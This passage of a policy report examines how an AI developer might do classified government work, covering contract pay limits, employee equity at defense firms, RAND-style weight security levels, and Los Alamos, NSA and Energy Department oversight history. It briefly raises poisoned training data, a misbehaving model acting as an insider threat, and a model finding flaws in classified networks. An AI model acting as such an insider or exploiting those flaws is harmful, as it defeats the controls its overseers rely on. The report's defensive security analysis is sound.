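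| Nonprofit FFRDC | Mostly the researchers, because the center has no stock to give |

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, a large developer could probably afford the pay that the government won't reimburse. Most of it is stock, and issuing new shares takes no cash but reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. For a developer worth $500 billion, issuing $1.43 billion in new shares each year would dilute them by about 0.3 percent a year. Shareholders might accept that if the classified work also helped the commercial business, but they would have less reason to if classification kept the results out of the company's products.

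The fee is unlikely to close the gap. Federal law limits a fixed fee for research to 15 percent of the contract's estimated cost, so that cost would have to be about $9.5 billion for the maximum fee to cover $1.43 billion. A contract to train frontier models could be that large, because it would include the computing. But an agency would probably resist paying a 15 percent fee on chips that the developer had simply bought or rented, and even if it paid, the developer would make no profit.

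### Why fixed-price commercial contracts are different

According to *FAR Overhaul*, the cost rules apply to a fixed-price contract only when the agency analyzes the seller's costs to set the price, or when a clause in the contract requires the two sides to determine or negotiate costs. If several developers compete to supply a model, or if one already sells it to businesses at a known price, the agency can judge the price without asking what the researchers earn. The developer can then cover its stock awards from its revenue, as it does when it sells to any other customer.

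The limit on reimbursable pay can still affect a fixed price. If only one developer can supply what an agency wants and there is no commercial price for comparison, the agency may build the price from the developer's estimated costs, and the limit will apply to those estimates. But the two sides have to agree only on the total, so the developer might get a price it can accept without winning every argument about pay.

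An executive order of April 30, 2026 made fixed prices the default for federal contracts. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) requires an agency head or a senior political appointee to approve most non-fixed-price contracts above $100 million at the Pentagon and $10 million at most civilian agencies. Research and development contracts are exempt from this approval, so an agency can still repay a developer's costs when nobody can predict the result.

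A fixed price works well for finished models, which the agency can test before it buys, but badly for secret research. A developer that promised to find every weakness in a cipher for a set sum could lose a lot of money or be paid for very little work. As a compromise, the developer could sell a fixed amount of effort, such as a year's work by 20 researchers, for a fixed price. The rules allow this when nobody can define the work precisely, but the agency would probably examine salaries to set the price, which would bring back the limit on reimbursable pay.

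A developer could sell access to its models at a commercial price under one contract and use a second, cost-reimbursement contract only for the small team doing secret research. It would have to keep the accounts separate and could not charge the government twice for the same researcher.

### Pay approval at the national laboratories

A national laboratory faces a second control on pay. Under its usual M&O terms, the Energy Department reviews the operator's whole pay system, including salary ranges, bonuses and benefits. Each year the operator proposes a budget for raises and supports it with surveys of what similar employers pay. The department's contracting officer then decides how much to reimburse. The department also approves the pay of the laboratory's director and certain other senior managers individually.

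These controls would probably restrict an AI team more than the $671,000 limit does. The department could approve a higher pay scale for AI researchers, based on what the developers pay, but the laboratory would then have to explain to its weapons designers why new colleagues earned two or three times as much. The laboratory could instead offer the AI team temporary bonuses, which are easier to end than a new salary scale but would also need approval.

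The operator has little money of its own to add to what the government reimburses. The unreimbursed pay in the example would be more than 22 times the largest fee the operator of Los Alamos could have earned in fiscal 2014. If a developer's parent company paid the difference instead, its researchers could keep their pay packages, but the laboratory's conflict-of-interest rules would limit their work.

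Before moving anyone, a developer should ask the department to approve the salary scale, the bonus plan and the rules on outside stock together. If the department approves only the salaries, a researcher could be left with $600,000 in cash and no way to replace the other $1.5 million.

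## Keep equity: what Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX show

A developer that wants stock to remain the largest part of its researchers' pay needs shares that hold their value while some of its work is secret. Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX have managed this. All three do classified work for the American government, pay staff partly in stock, and have given them ways to sell it.

Besides options, the usual form of equity is the restricted stock unit (RSU), a promise of one share. The employee receives the share when the unit "vests", after staying for an agreed time. A vested share in a private company is still hard to convert to cash, because there is no public market for it.

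### Palantir: a long wait, then a public market

Palantir, founded in 2003, pays staff in both stock options and restricted stock units. Employees had few chances to sell their shares until September 30, 2020, when the company listed its existing shares on the New York Stock Exchange without issuing new ones (a direct listing). Holders could sell about a fifth of their shares at first and the rest from early 2021. The shares opened at $10 and traded at about $136 by the end of June 2025, which valued the company at more than $300 billion.

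Palantir recorded $684 million of stock-based pay in 2025, according to edgar.tools, a website that extracts figures from securities filings. Fortune (2026) reports that headcount grew 13 percent that year, which brings it to roughly 4,400 and the average stock-based pay to about $155,000 per employee. In 2021, the company recorded $778 million for about 2,900 people, or roughly $266,000 each.

These averages are a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer receives, because a few executives receive a large part of the total. In August 2020, shortly before its listing, Palantir gave certain officers options on 162 million shares, according to edgar.tools' *Stock-Based Compensation*. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Legal Chief's 2025 Pay Package Increased to $28 Million* reports that the company's legal chief had a base salary of $442,925 in 2025 and a package of $28 million, mostly stock. Palantir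 also records the cost of each award at its value on the day it is granted, so an RSU granted at $20 is recorded as a $20 cost even if the employee later sells the share for $136.

### Anduril: sales that the company arranges

Anduril is still private and files no annual report, so outsiders cannot check its mix of options and RSUs, its vesting terms or its total stock pay. Its share price is easier to follow, because investors and journalists report it whenever the company raises money.

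Anduril's staff get cash through tender offers, in which a company arranges for them to sell shares at a set price. In October 2026 eligible employees could sell at $94.80 a share (Ramesh, 2026, *Anduril sets $90 billion valuation in employee share sale*). The offer covered $1.3 billion of stock and valued Anduril at $90 billion, up from $61 billion in May (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). Investors had valued it at $30.5 billion in June 2025.

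The offer covered only about 1.4 percent of the company's value, so most of its shareholders' wealth remained in unsold shares. The price also depends on what a few investors think. In July, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) reported discussions at a higher figure than the one staff received three months later.

### SpaceX: regular sales, then a public offering

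SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has disclosed much more. The prospectus for its public offering, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists the options its executives hold. Their exercise prices show how the company's valuation rose, after adjustment for a five-for-one stock split:

| Date | One share | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | $4.40 | Option grant |
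| April 2021 | $8.40 | Option grant |
| April 2022 | $11.20 | Option grant |
| May 2023 | $15.40 | Option grant |
| May 2024 | $19.40 | Option grant |
| May 2025 | $37.00 | Option grant, using an outside valuation |
| October 2025 | $42.40 | Option grant, using an outside valuation |
| June 2026 | $135.00 | Public offering |
| August 4, 2026 | $125.33 | Stock market |

The offering valued SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion. Part of the increase since October reflects the company's purchase of the AI developer xAI in February 2026.

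Some SpaceX employees can exchange salary for RSUs. Another program offers a choice of cash, RSUs or options. Under it, a fifth of the long-term award for Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, comes as cash or RSUs that vest after six months. The rest comes as cash or RSUs that vest over five years, or options that vest over six. American staff can also buy shares through payroll deductions at a discount of up to 15 percent. Stock matters more to them because SpaceX made no contributions to their retirement accounts in 2025.

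Total stock pay per employee is harder to establish. The satellite internet division alone recorded $252 million in stock pay in the first half of 2026, but the company's 22,000 employees work across three divisions.

Before the offering, SpaceX held regular sales in which staff could sell their shares for cash. News reports put the share price at $185 in December 2024 and $212 in July 2025. Adjusted for the split, these prices are $37 and $42.40, the same values the company used for its option grants in 2025. So a private company can give its staff a fairly reliable share price without a stock exchange.

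They could not sell as soon as the company went public. Most existing holders had agreed to wait up to 180 days, though some shares were released earlier. The first release, of up to 911.5 million shares, came two trading days after the first quarterly results. Holders could have sold more then if the price had stayed at least 30 percent above the offering price. Instead, the shares peaked at $211 within days of the June 12 offering and had lost about half of that by early August, Fortune (2026) reports. They closed below the offering price on the day of the results, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). By the time engineers could sell, their shares were worth much less than they had been in June.

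### Why investors accept the secrecy

At all three companies, the product is less secret than the government's use of it. SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 larger national security missions in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The satellite a rocket carries may be classified, but the same type of rocket launches commercial satellites, and anyone can count the launches. Palantir sells much the same software to intelligence agencies and manufacturers. An investor can value the rocket or the software without knowing what a spy agency does with it.

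The companies also paid for much of the development themselves and sell the result. All of SpaceX's launch contracts with federal agencies have firm fixed prices, so the company keeps whatever it saves by reusing a rocket, and shareholders buy a stake in that possible profit.

Sales outside the government also support the price. SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), and federal agencies supplied about a fifth of it, or about $3.7 billion. Starlink, the company's satellite internet business, was the only profitable unit. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year, about four times what all federal agencies paid in 2025.

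Anduril is the exception, since nearly all its customers are governments. Its investors are betting that it will take business from older contractors and sell to American allies. So commercial revenue isn't essential if investors expect fast growth.

A rough comparison with Lockheed shows how much that expectation is worth:

| Company | Value | Annual revenue | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
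| Palantir | Over $300 billion, mid-2025 | $2.9 billion, 2024 | Over 100 |
| SpaceX | $1.77 trillion, June 2026 | $18.7 billion, 2025 | About 95 |
| Anduril | $30.5 billion, June 2025 | About $1 billion, 2024 | About 30 |
| Lockheed Martin | About $110 billion, mid-2025 | $71 billion, 2024 | About 1.5 |

Lockheed's shares are valuable, but the company sells mainly to one customer and investors expect it to grow slowly, so the stock pays a steady dividend and rarely makes an engineer rich. If an AI developer did only classified work, its stock would come to resemble Lockheed's, whatever the equity terms in its contract.

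### How much of each business is classified

None of the three companies publishes the share of its revenue that comes from classified work, but government revenue sets a rough ceiling. Classified work for the United States probably brought in well under a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, because the federal total includes NASA missions and other unclassified work. American agencies supplied about 42 percent of Palantir's revenue in 2024, some of it for civilian health programs. For Anduril, the ceiling isn't useful because almost all of its sales are to governments.

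Palantir and SpaceX are good evidence that staff can hold valuable stock in a business with a substantial classified part. Neither shows that the stock would keep its value if most of the business were secret. Anduril might show this, but too little about the company is public to tell.

### SpaceX's AI researchers are a separate case

SpaceX is both a cleared contractor and an AI developer. Through xAI it makes the Grok models, and it is one of the six AI companies in the White House's voluntary safety accord of September 2026. But the filing does not show that frontier AI researchers there already hold both clearances and startup stock.

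SpaceX's main stock plan covers employees of the company and its affiliates, so a Grok researcher can receive the same shares as a rocket engineer. SpaceX also replaced Musk's performance award from xAI with restricted SpaceX shares.

The workplaces are separate. The engineers who design and train Grok work in Palo Alto, California, at a site that SpaceX chose partly to attract AI researchers. The main training computers are in and around Memphis, Tennessee. The company does not mention classified work in its descriptions of these sites.

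SpaceX says that certain contracts require cleared facilities and that "certain of our employees" need personal clearances, but it does not say how many employees or in which division. It lists AI products among the things it sells to the government. xAI's agreement to supply models for classified networks probably requires some cleared support staff, but the researchers who train the next Grok may have no clearances.

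SpaceX shows that people who work on secret satellites and people who do open AI research can hold shares in the same company. An AI developer could copy this arrangement for a small secret division, but it would still have to find out whether leading researchers would agree to hold security clearances.

### Pricing a secret

A company whose main asset is secret could still get a valuation. It could hire an appraiser with a clearance, show them the contracts and test results, and publish only the price per share. That price would be enough to set the terms of an option or calculate an employee's tax.

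Finding a buyer at that price would be harder. Outside investors would have to trust an appraisal they could not check, and most would demand a discount. American securities law also generally forbids insiders to trade on important nonpublic information without first disclosing it. A researcher who knows that a classified training run has failed cannot disclose the failure, so may be unable to sell.

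Executives often avoid this problem by scheduling their share sales at a moment when they know nothing important that the public doesn't. Someone who works on a company's central secret every day may never have such a moment. The problem is smaller when the secret work is a minor part of the business, because a result that would barely move the share price doesn't count as important information.

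The company could buy the shares itself, since its cleared directors know what the researcher knows. It could do this once or twice a year at the price the cleared appraiser sets. It would need a lot of cash. Its directors would also have a reason to prefer a low price, so the appraiser should report to someone else, such as an outside director with a clearance.

### What investors and auditors may learn

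Securities rules allow a company to leave classified information out of its public filings. It must still report its overall revenue, profits and debts, so investors usually see how a secret program affects the company's finances but not why. In July 2025, for example, Lockheed reported a $950 million loss on a classified aircraft program without saying what it was building. SpaceX names NASA as a customer but does not name the intelligence agencies it works for.

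Auditors can see more because large accounting firms employ people with clearances. They still need the sponsoring agency's permission to review a particular program, and the Navy's A-12 program showed that access rules can keep the right reviewer out. Under a 1977 law, an agency head with authority from the president can even excuse a company in writing from the normal rules on bookkeeping and financial controls in a national security matter. Each exemption lasts a year unless the agency renews it.

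Investors can accept this when the hidden program is one of many. They would know much less if a developer's only important model were classified. The developer's revenue might be public, but nobody outside could judge whether the model was ahead of its competitors or whether the next one would work. A developer should ask its sponsor to agree in advance on what it may publish, including at least the contract's total value, length and termination terms.

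### If the government becomes the only buyer

Suppose investors value a developer at $500 billion because they expect it to sell AI to businesses around the world. The government then makes all its models secret and pays it $10 billion a year, of which $1 billion is profit. At 20 times annual profit, the company would be worth $20 billion, or 4 percent of the earlier figure. A researcher's yearly stock award of $1.5 million would shrink to $60,000. Options granted at the old price would be worthless.

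The government could prevent this by paying a much higher price, but taxpayers would then be replacing the profits the company had hoped to earn from the whole market. Congress would probably object to that more strongly than it objected to executive pay.

A ban on releasing one model would do less damage. The developer could keep selling its older models, and the loss would depend on how soon competitors overtook them. The developer's right to compensation is uncertain. An inventor under a patent secrecy order can claim payment for the damage the order causes, but no similar law covers a model that nobody has tried to patent.

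The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and this could apply to a model's weights. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be such property. It also ruled that a company had no claim over data it had submitted knowing that the government could use or disclose them. A developer that hands over its weights under a vague contract could lose its claim in the same way.

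If the developer could keep using its own copy of the weights, its commercial business could continue, and the main danger would be that the government passed the weights to a competitor. If it couldn't, any compensation would go to the company first. In many private companies, investors with preferred shares get their money back before holders of common stock, so employees could receive little even from a payment that looked generous.

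SpaceX offers a better model for sharing property with the government. It builds launch pads on land it leases at federal sites, and when a lease ends, it normally hands over the improvements. Shareholders can accept that because the company keeps its rocket designs. A developer could likewise agree to hand over a data center it builds on government land, as long as the contract lets it keep the weights and sell the models.

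### When staff own shares

Stock gives researchers a reason to stay and to make the company succeed, but it can also give them a stake in what their research finds. If a safety researcher finds a dangerous ability in a new model, reporting it might delay a release and reduce the value of the researcher's shares. Ordinary companies have this problem too, but outsiders can eventually test their products, whereas classification could hide an unreported danger for years.

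Owning shares can also bias tests of competitors' models, as it would at a research center run by a developer. At SpaceX the bias could be for or against Claude, because Claude competes with Grok but Anthropic is one of SpaceX's largest customers.

The company's interests can also conflict with its customer's. SpaceX warns investors that it may prioritize launching its own payloads over additional government contracts as it pursues its plans for computing in orbit. A developer short of chips would likewise have to choose between a secret project and its paying customers, and staff with stock would generally gain more if it favored the customers.

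Existing rules require contractor employees who help an agency buy goods or services to disclose financial interests that could affect their work, but the rules cover researchers who test their own employer's models much less fully. Making everyone sell their shares would remove the conflict of interest, but also the main reason to keep equity. A more practical rule would let researchers keep stock while they build models and leave final decisions on safety and purchasing to people who own none.

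### Cash in place of shares

If the secret work would make the shares unattractive, the developer can offer its staff something else. Each substitute solves a different problem:

- **Profit-sharing** gives the team part of what the contract earns. It is easy to explain and needs no share price. But if a $1 billion contract paid a 7 percent fee and 300 researchers split a third of it, each would get about $78,000.
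- **A buyout** pays researchers for the unvested stock they give up, at its value before the work became secret. It also removes their financial interest in the company. For 300 people with $4.5 million each, it would cost $1.35 billion, and some might leave as soon as they had the money.
- **Awards for results** pay a fixed sum when the team reaches a technical goal. SpaceX's finance chief has options that vest as the cost of reaching orbit falls by 50, 80 and 90 percent. A secret AI team could have similar goals and receive cash, though a badly chosen goal might reward speed over safety.
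- **Cash that vests over several years** encourages people to stay. SpaceX already offers it as an alternative to stock.

The main argument for a substitute is that it would be unfair for researchers who accept classified work at the government's request to lose most of their pay because secrecy has ruined the share price. The main argument against is that cash at today's value does not replace the chance of a much larger gain, which is why many people join a startup. A SpaceX engineer who had taken $8.40 in cash in 2021 instead of a share would have missed a fifteenfold increase by August 2026.

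For a small secret team inside a commercial developer, ordinary company shares are still the best choice, with regular chances to sell them back. A team that moves entirely into classified work should get a buyout of its old stock and multi-year cash awards for the new work. The developer and its sponsor need to agree on the price and on who pays before anyone moves, because the staff will have much less bargaining power once their shares have lost value.

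## Run daily research under classified security

Researchers with clearances and good pay must still follow the security rules for classified work, which limit what computers they can use, whom they can ask for help and where they can travel. Nobody has published a measurement of how much these rules would slow frontier AI research. The best guides are recent security proposals and the records of Los Alamos and the NSA.

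### What developers do now

AI developers have begun to adopt some of the security practices used in classified work. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, according to a Financial Times report described by Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there, and that foreign states might pressure employees after they join.

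Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on July 21, 2026, that the government was doing too little to help protect AI labs from spies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that years of focus on terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), the White House had told agencies to help protect AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence program like the one it had set up for quantum computing.

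Some known security weaknesses are ordinary. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited release. Copying a model's weights is much more serious than using the model, and researchers at some developers still keep weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI.

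### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed the usual scale for comparing developers' security in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
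| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading spy agencies in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates from the outside that the leading developers are at about level 3, since developers do not publish their levels. If the estimate is right, these developers could stop a criminal gang but not a determined foreign state, the attacker that most worries Aschenbrenner and Harris and Harris.

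Two documents from 2026 describe what the higher levels would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules for level 5, written with advice from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and secure chips.

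*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the methods and know-how behind better models. It treats levels 1 and 2 as ordinary good practice. Level 3 begins to limit how people work, and levels 4 and 5 would probably reshape the whole organization. Methods are harder to protect than a file of weights because employees can pass them on in conversation.

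Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that most staff would not have to work in secure rooms, because most do not need to read the full weights. But the draft standard also covers research software and model outputs, and it requires a secure room for every terminal on the protected network. Protecting methods as well as weights could therefore bring most research staff under the rules.

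### A working day at level 5

Suppose a researcher is trying to make training more efficient. Her day under the strictest proposed rules would go roughly like this.

She leaves her phone and smartwatch outside, because a hacked device could record a conversation or photograph a screen. She enters through a small chamber with two interlocking doors that stop strangers from following her in. Her office is built like a SCIF, with soundproof walls and usually no windows. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a nearby spy could otherwise use to work out what the machines are doing.

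Two authorized people must be in the room at all times, so that nobody can steal or sabotage anything unobserved. If a training run fails at midnight, a researcher cannot come in alone to fix it.

Her computer is on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. A hacker abroad cannot reach it directly, and she cannot email a file out, look up a paper online or download software. Anything from outside first goes to a separate staging area, where automated tools look for hidden attacks, such as training data designed to make a model misbehave, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

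The weights are in an even more restricted part of the network, called a weight enclave. She has to submit finished code for testing, and it runs there only after it is digitally signed. This stops careless or malicious code from copying the weights, but it seriously hinders researchers who study a model's internal workings through many quick experiments.

The connection out of the enclave is deliberately slow. At one megabit per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to leave, which gives the security team time to notice. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and software logs what the researcher does and looks for unusual behavior.

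When she leaves, guards may check her bag for drives and printouts. She cannot work on secret methods from home. Security staff review her papers, blog posts and social media profiles for accidental leaks. She must report relationships that a foreign state could use to pressure her, and get approval before traveling to risky countries. RAND's level 5 could bar some trips and might require her to live on site.

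### Asking another team for help

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the drawbacks of need-to-know rules with a hypothetical researcher, Dr. Chen. She chooses training data and wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on it.

| Level | How Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
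| 3 | A member of the other team writes a summary without the secret details, and software logs the transfer |
| 4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark that would identify her copy if it leaked |
| 5 | She does not know who is on the other team; an office passes on her request, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people deliver it on a portable drive |

At level 1, a thief with one employee's password could read every team's work, whereas at level 5 a foreign state would have to break into each team separately. But Chen never sees the recipe, so she cannot spot mistakes or suggest improvements, and every follow-up question has to take the same route.

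Wartime Los Alamos operated under a compromise between secrecy and open discussion. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted strict separation between teams, but Oppenheimer held a weekly meeting where the scientific staff could discuss each other's problems. The physicist Richard Feynman described a group of young soldiers who did calculations without knowing what they were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, they solved nine in three months. The group also improved its methods, so the explanation may not account for the whole gain, but the story suggests that secrecy between colleagues can slow research considerably. Openness also carried a security risk, since Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists, was spying for the Soviet Union.

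### Which AI research would suffer most

Exchange between teams would probably suffer most, because a better model often depends on combining improvements in data, software and training methods. RAND consulted 20 experts, who gave informed opinions rather than measurements. They broadly agreed that strong protection requires separating teams and that the highest levels of protection would be costly, but disagreed on whether the benefits were worth it. Some cybersecurity experts also doubted the value of measures such as soundproofing, which those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered essential.

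User feedback would suffer almost as much, because a secret model has no public users. Giving only some customers access is difficult. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners, including the company's foreign employees, from using its Mythos model. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending access for all customers, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

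If the developer sells the model instead, competitors can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation that secure rooms cannot prevent. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation by China (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

Security rules would hinder large experiments mainly if they ran at several sites. The draft standard requires each weight enclave to be in one facility, and staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues say this might make training across distant sites impossible, but suggest that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day. The weapons laboratories' Chandler prototype also relied on infrequent exchanges, but nobody has trained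 a leading model under these rules.

Open-source tools would be less of a problem because a developer can copy them onto the isolated network. Screening would still delay each update, and reviewers would have to check any improvements researchers made before they shared them with the public. RAND's level 4 bans outside AI coding assistants, but a frontier developer can run its own inside the network.

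Isolation might also hinder research less as AI does more of the work. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for developers close to automating AI research, whose models could write and run experiments inside the protected network. But a model that behaves badly could be an insider threat, and the first draft of the standard leaves specific protections against that for later versions.

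### Los Alamos from 1999 to 2004

Los Alamos had most of the basic protections in the 1990s but still had serious security problems. In March 1999 the laboratory fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked on weapons software, during an investigation into whether China had obtained the design of an American warhead. Investigators found that he had copied many secret files from the classified network to an unclassified one, and then to portable tapes.

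Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets. The judge freed him and apologized for how the government had treated him. The government never proved that he gave anything to a foreign state.

The case supports strict controls on copying, since a separate network did little good when one employee could move the files himself. It is also a warning about how investigators choose suspects. Robert Vrooman, the laboratory's former counterintelligence chief, said Lee's ethnicity had been a major factor. Some academic groups urged Asian American scientists not to apply to the laboratories. An AI developer with many Chinese-born researchers could lose far more people from a similar reaction.

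In May 2000, as a wildfire approached, Los Alamos staff found that two hard drives with information on disarming nuclear weapons were missing from a vault. The drives turned up behind a photocopier in June. The FBI questioned employees and gave some of them polygraph tests, but it found no evidence of spying, and prosecutors charged nobody. Although a logbook would have cost almost nothing, staff did not have to sign out the drives, so there was no record of who had taken them.

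Congress responded to the two cases by requiring polygraph tests for thousands of laboratory employees. In 2002 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, illustrated the tests' inaccuracy with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, and reducing that number to about 40 would mean missing eight of the spies. At a developer with 1,000 researchers, the more sensitive test would flag about 160 innocent people. The Energy Department cut back its routine testing in 2006.

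The most expensive episode began in July 2004, when Los Alamos could not find two classified computer disks. A week later, a laser injured a student's eye. The director, Pete Nanos, stopped nearly all work at the laboratory on July 16. Low-risk work restarted within weeks, but some of the most hazardous work did not resume until early 2005. GAO reported that the laboratory estimated the cost at about $121 million, while the Energy Department's estimate was as high as $370 million.

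Investigators concluded that the missing disks had never existed. Staff had only created inventory labels for them. The shutdown also dealt with safety, so security accounts for only part of the cost, but a record-keeping error had helped stop work at a national laboratory. The risk would be higher at an AI project that moved large amounts of data on portable drives. A developer should therefore agree with its sponsor in advance that a missing item stops work only in the area where it could have gone missing.

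### Snowden and the limits of a clearance

Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance and worked as a system administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. The job let him copy far more than any ordinary analyst needed. In 2013 he gave journalists a large number of secret files on American surveillance. The House Intelligence Committee later said he had taken 1.5 million documents, though he did not give all of them to journalists. His supporters point out that he exposed the mass collection of Americans' phone records, which Congress ended in 2015 and a federal appeals court later found illegal.

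The NSA then required two people to approve high-risk tasks, monitored staff for unusual behavior and carried out independent audits. Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer after the leak, told AI Frontiers that the NSA had to accept that "trusted insiders could pose real threats."

The evidence on how well this worked is mixed. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully carried out its planned reforms, including reducing the number of people with special access to its systems. The same year the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another Booz Allen employee, who had been taking secret files home for about two decades. Much of this happened before the reforms, but the new monitoring had not exposed him quickly. Outsiders cannot tell how many leaks the measures prevented, because deterred leaks leave no public record.

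A developer will find it more dependable to limit what one administrator can copy than to try to identify every disloyal employee. The limits on the weight enclave do this well for weights but do little to stop someone from memorizing a training method. Staff also need a safe way to report illegal or dangerous work, so that they have an alternative to leaking. RAND recommends providing one from level 2 upward.

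### AI models and flaws in classified networks

Isolated networks can contain weaknesses that an insider or an AI model inside the network could exploit. On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more limited account. The official said intelligence agencies had been testing their own systems with Mythos, and the model found certain weaknesses within hours but could not necessarily exploit them that quickly. SecurityWeek, which carried the story, reported that the NSA declined to comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) adds that nobody has claimed an outside attacker broke in. Warner's version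 is secondhand and the official's account comes from one anonymous source, so the public evidence supports fast discovery of flaws but not a successful break-in.

CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that the weapons laboratories' air-gapped networks can still be attacked, and that the less restricted research systems around them offer other ways in. The developer of a secret AI project should use its best models to look for flaws in its secure network before it moves any model weights there, and repeat the test whenever a more capable model becomes available.

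### Start with a trial

A developer can begin with measures that barely affect most researchers: removing model weights from laptops, requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights, and slowing the connections out of the servers that store them. It should also start planning secure buildings and chips early, because it cannot add them quickly in an emergency.

Before moving everyone, the developer should put one team of 20 or 30 people on an isolated network for three months and compare that team with a similar one off the network. It could count completed experiments, resignations, and days spent waiting for software or for answers from other teams. The sponsor should pay for the trial and let the developer publish the general results, since every later project will need the same numbers.

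## Keep the operator's authority: the record of the national laboratories

A developer that moves into a government laboratory could keep its own managers and still lose control of its research. Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratories were originally meant to let the government decide what work it needed and the operator decide how to do it. *Executive Report* (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015) reviewed all 17 national laboratories for Congress and found that the Energy Department had taken over much of the decision-making about how the work was done.

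### How the department took over

The department's written rules for its laboratories are called directives, and each M&O contract lists the ones that apply. Under the standard contract clause, the department can add a directive to the list without the operator's consent, though it must first give notice and let the operator comment. A contract can therefore become much stricter within a few years of the operator signing it. By 1995, the directives contained about 30,000 separate requirements at some of the major laboratories, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995). Some requirements were responses to a single mistake, as when everyone who drove on laboratory business had to take defensive-driving lessons after one contractor's employee had a car accident.

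The department also began to approve routine transactions. When one laboratory wanted an outside firm to run its cafeteria, it had to write a complete workforce restructuring plan for 22 workers. Glauthier and colleagues repeat a common complaint that almost anyone in the chain of approval can reject a request, but only the person at the top can approve it. Each level also adds a margin of safety, so the final decision can be more cautious than anyone intended.

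Audits multiplied because each agency and office ran its own. In 1995 a laboratory could expect 200 to 400 oversight reviews a year, and one audit team had 150 members. The department's local supervisors, known as site offices, added more checks. Livermore's site office made over 1,000 walk-through inspections a year in addition to its formal audits. In the weapons program, at least 12 layers of management separated the assistant secretary in Washington from a bench scientist.

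Budget rules also limited the operator's choices. Congress provided the money for nuclear weapons work in fiscal 2014 as one appropriation, but legal limits divided it among 70 programs and projects. The department then split it further by activity and site, into 1,278 separate pots. A laboratory director who wanted to move money from a failing experiment to a promising one might need permission from Washington.

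The annual fee gave managers a reason to go along with this, and Glauthier and colleagues found that yearly grading encouraged "excessive box checking". Los Alamos's operator could earn a fee from the department equal to 3.17 percent of the laboratory's budget, compared with an average of 1.76 percent across the laboratories.

Scandals sped up the process. After the security failures at Los Alamos in 1999, Congress created the NNSA as a partly independent agency inside the Energy Department. Its staff duplicated work that the department's staff already did, so the laboratories had to satisfy two sets of officials. Later failures in safety, security and construction led Congress to tighten its budget controls and order more studies.

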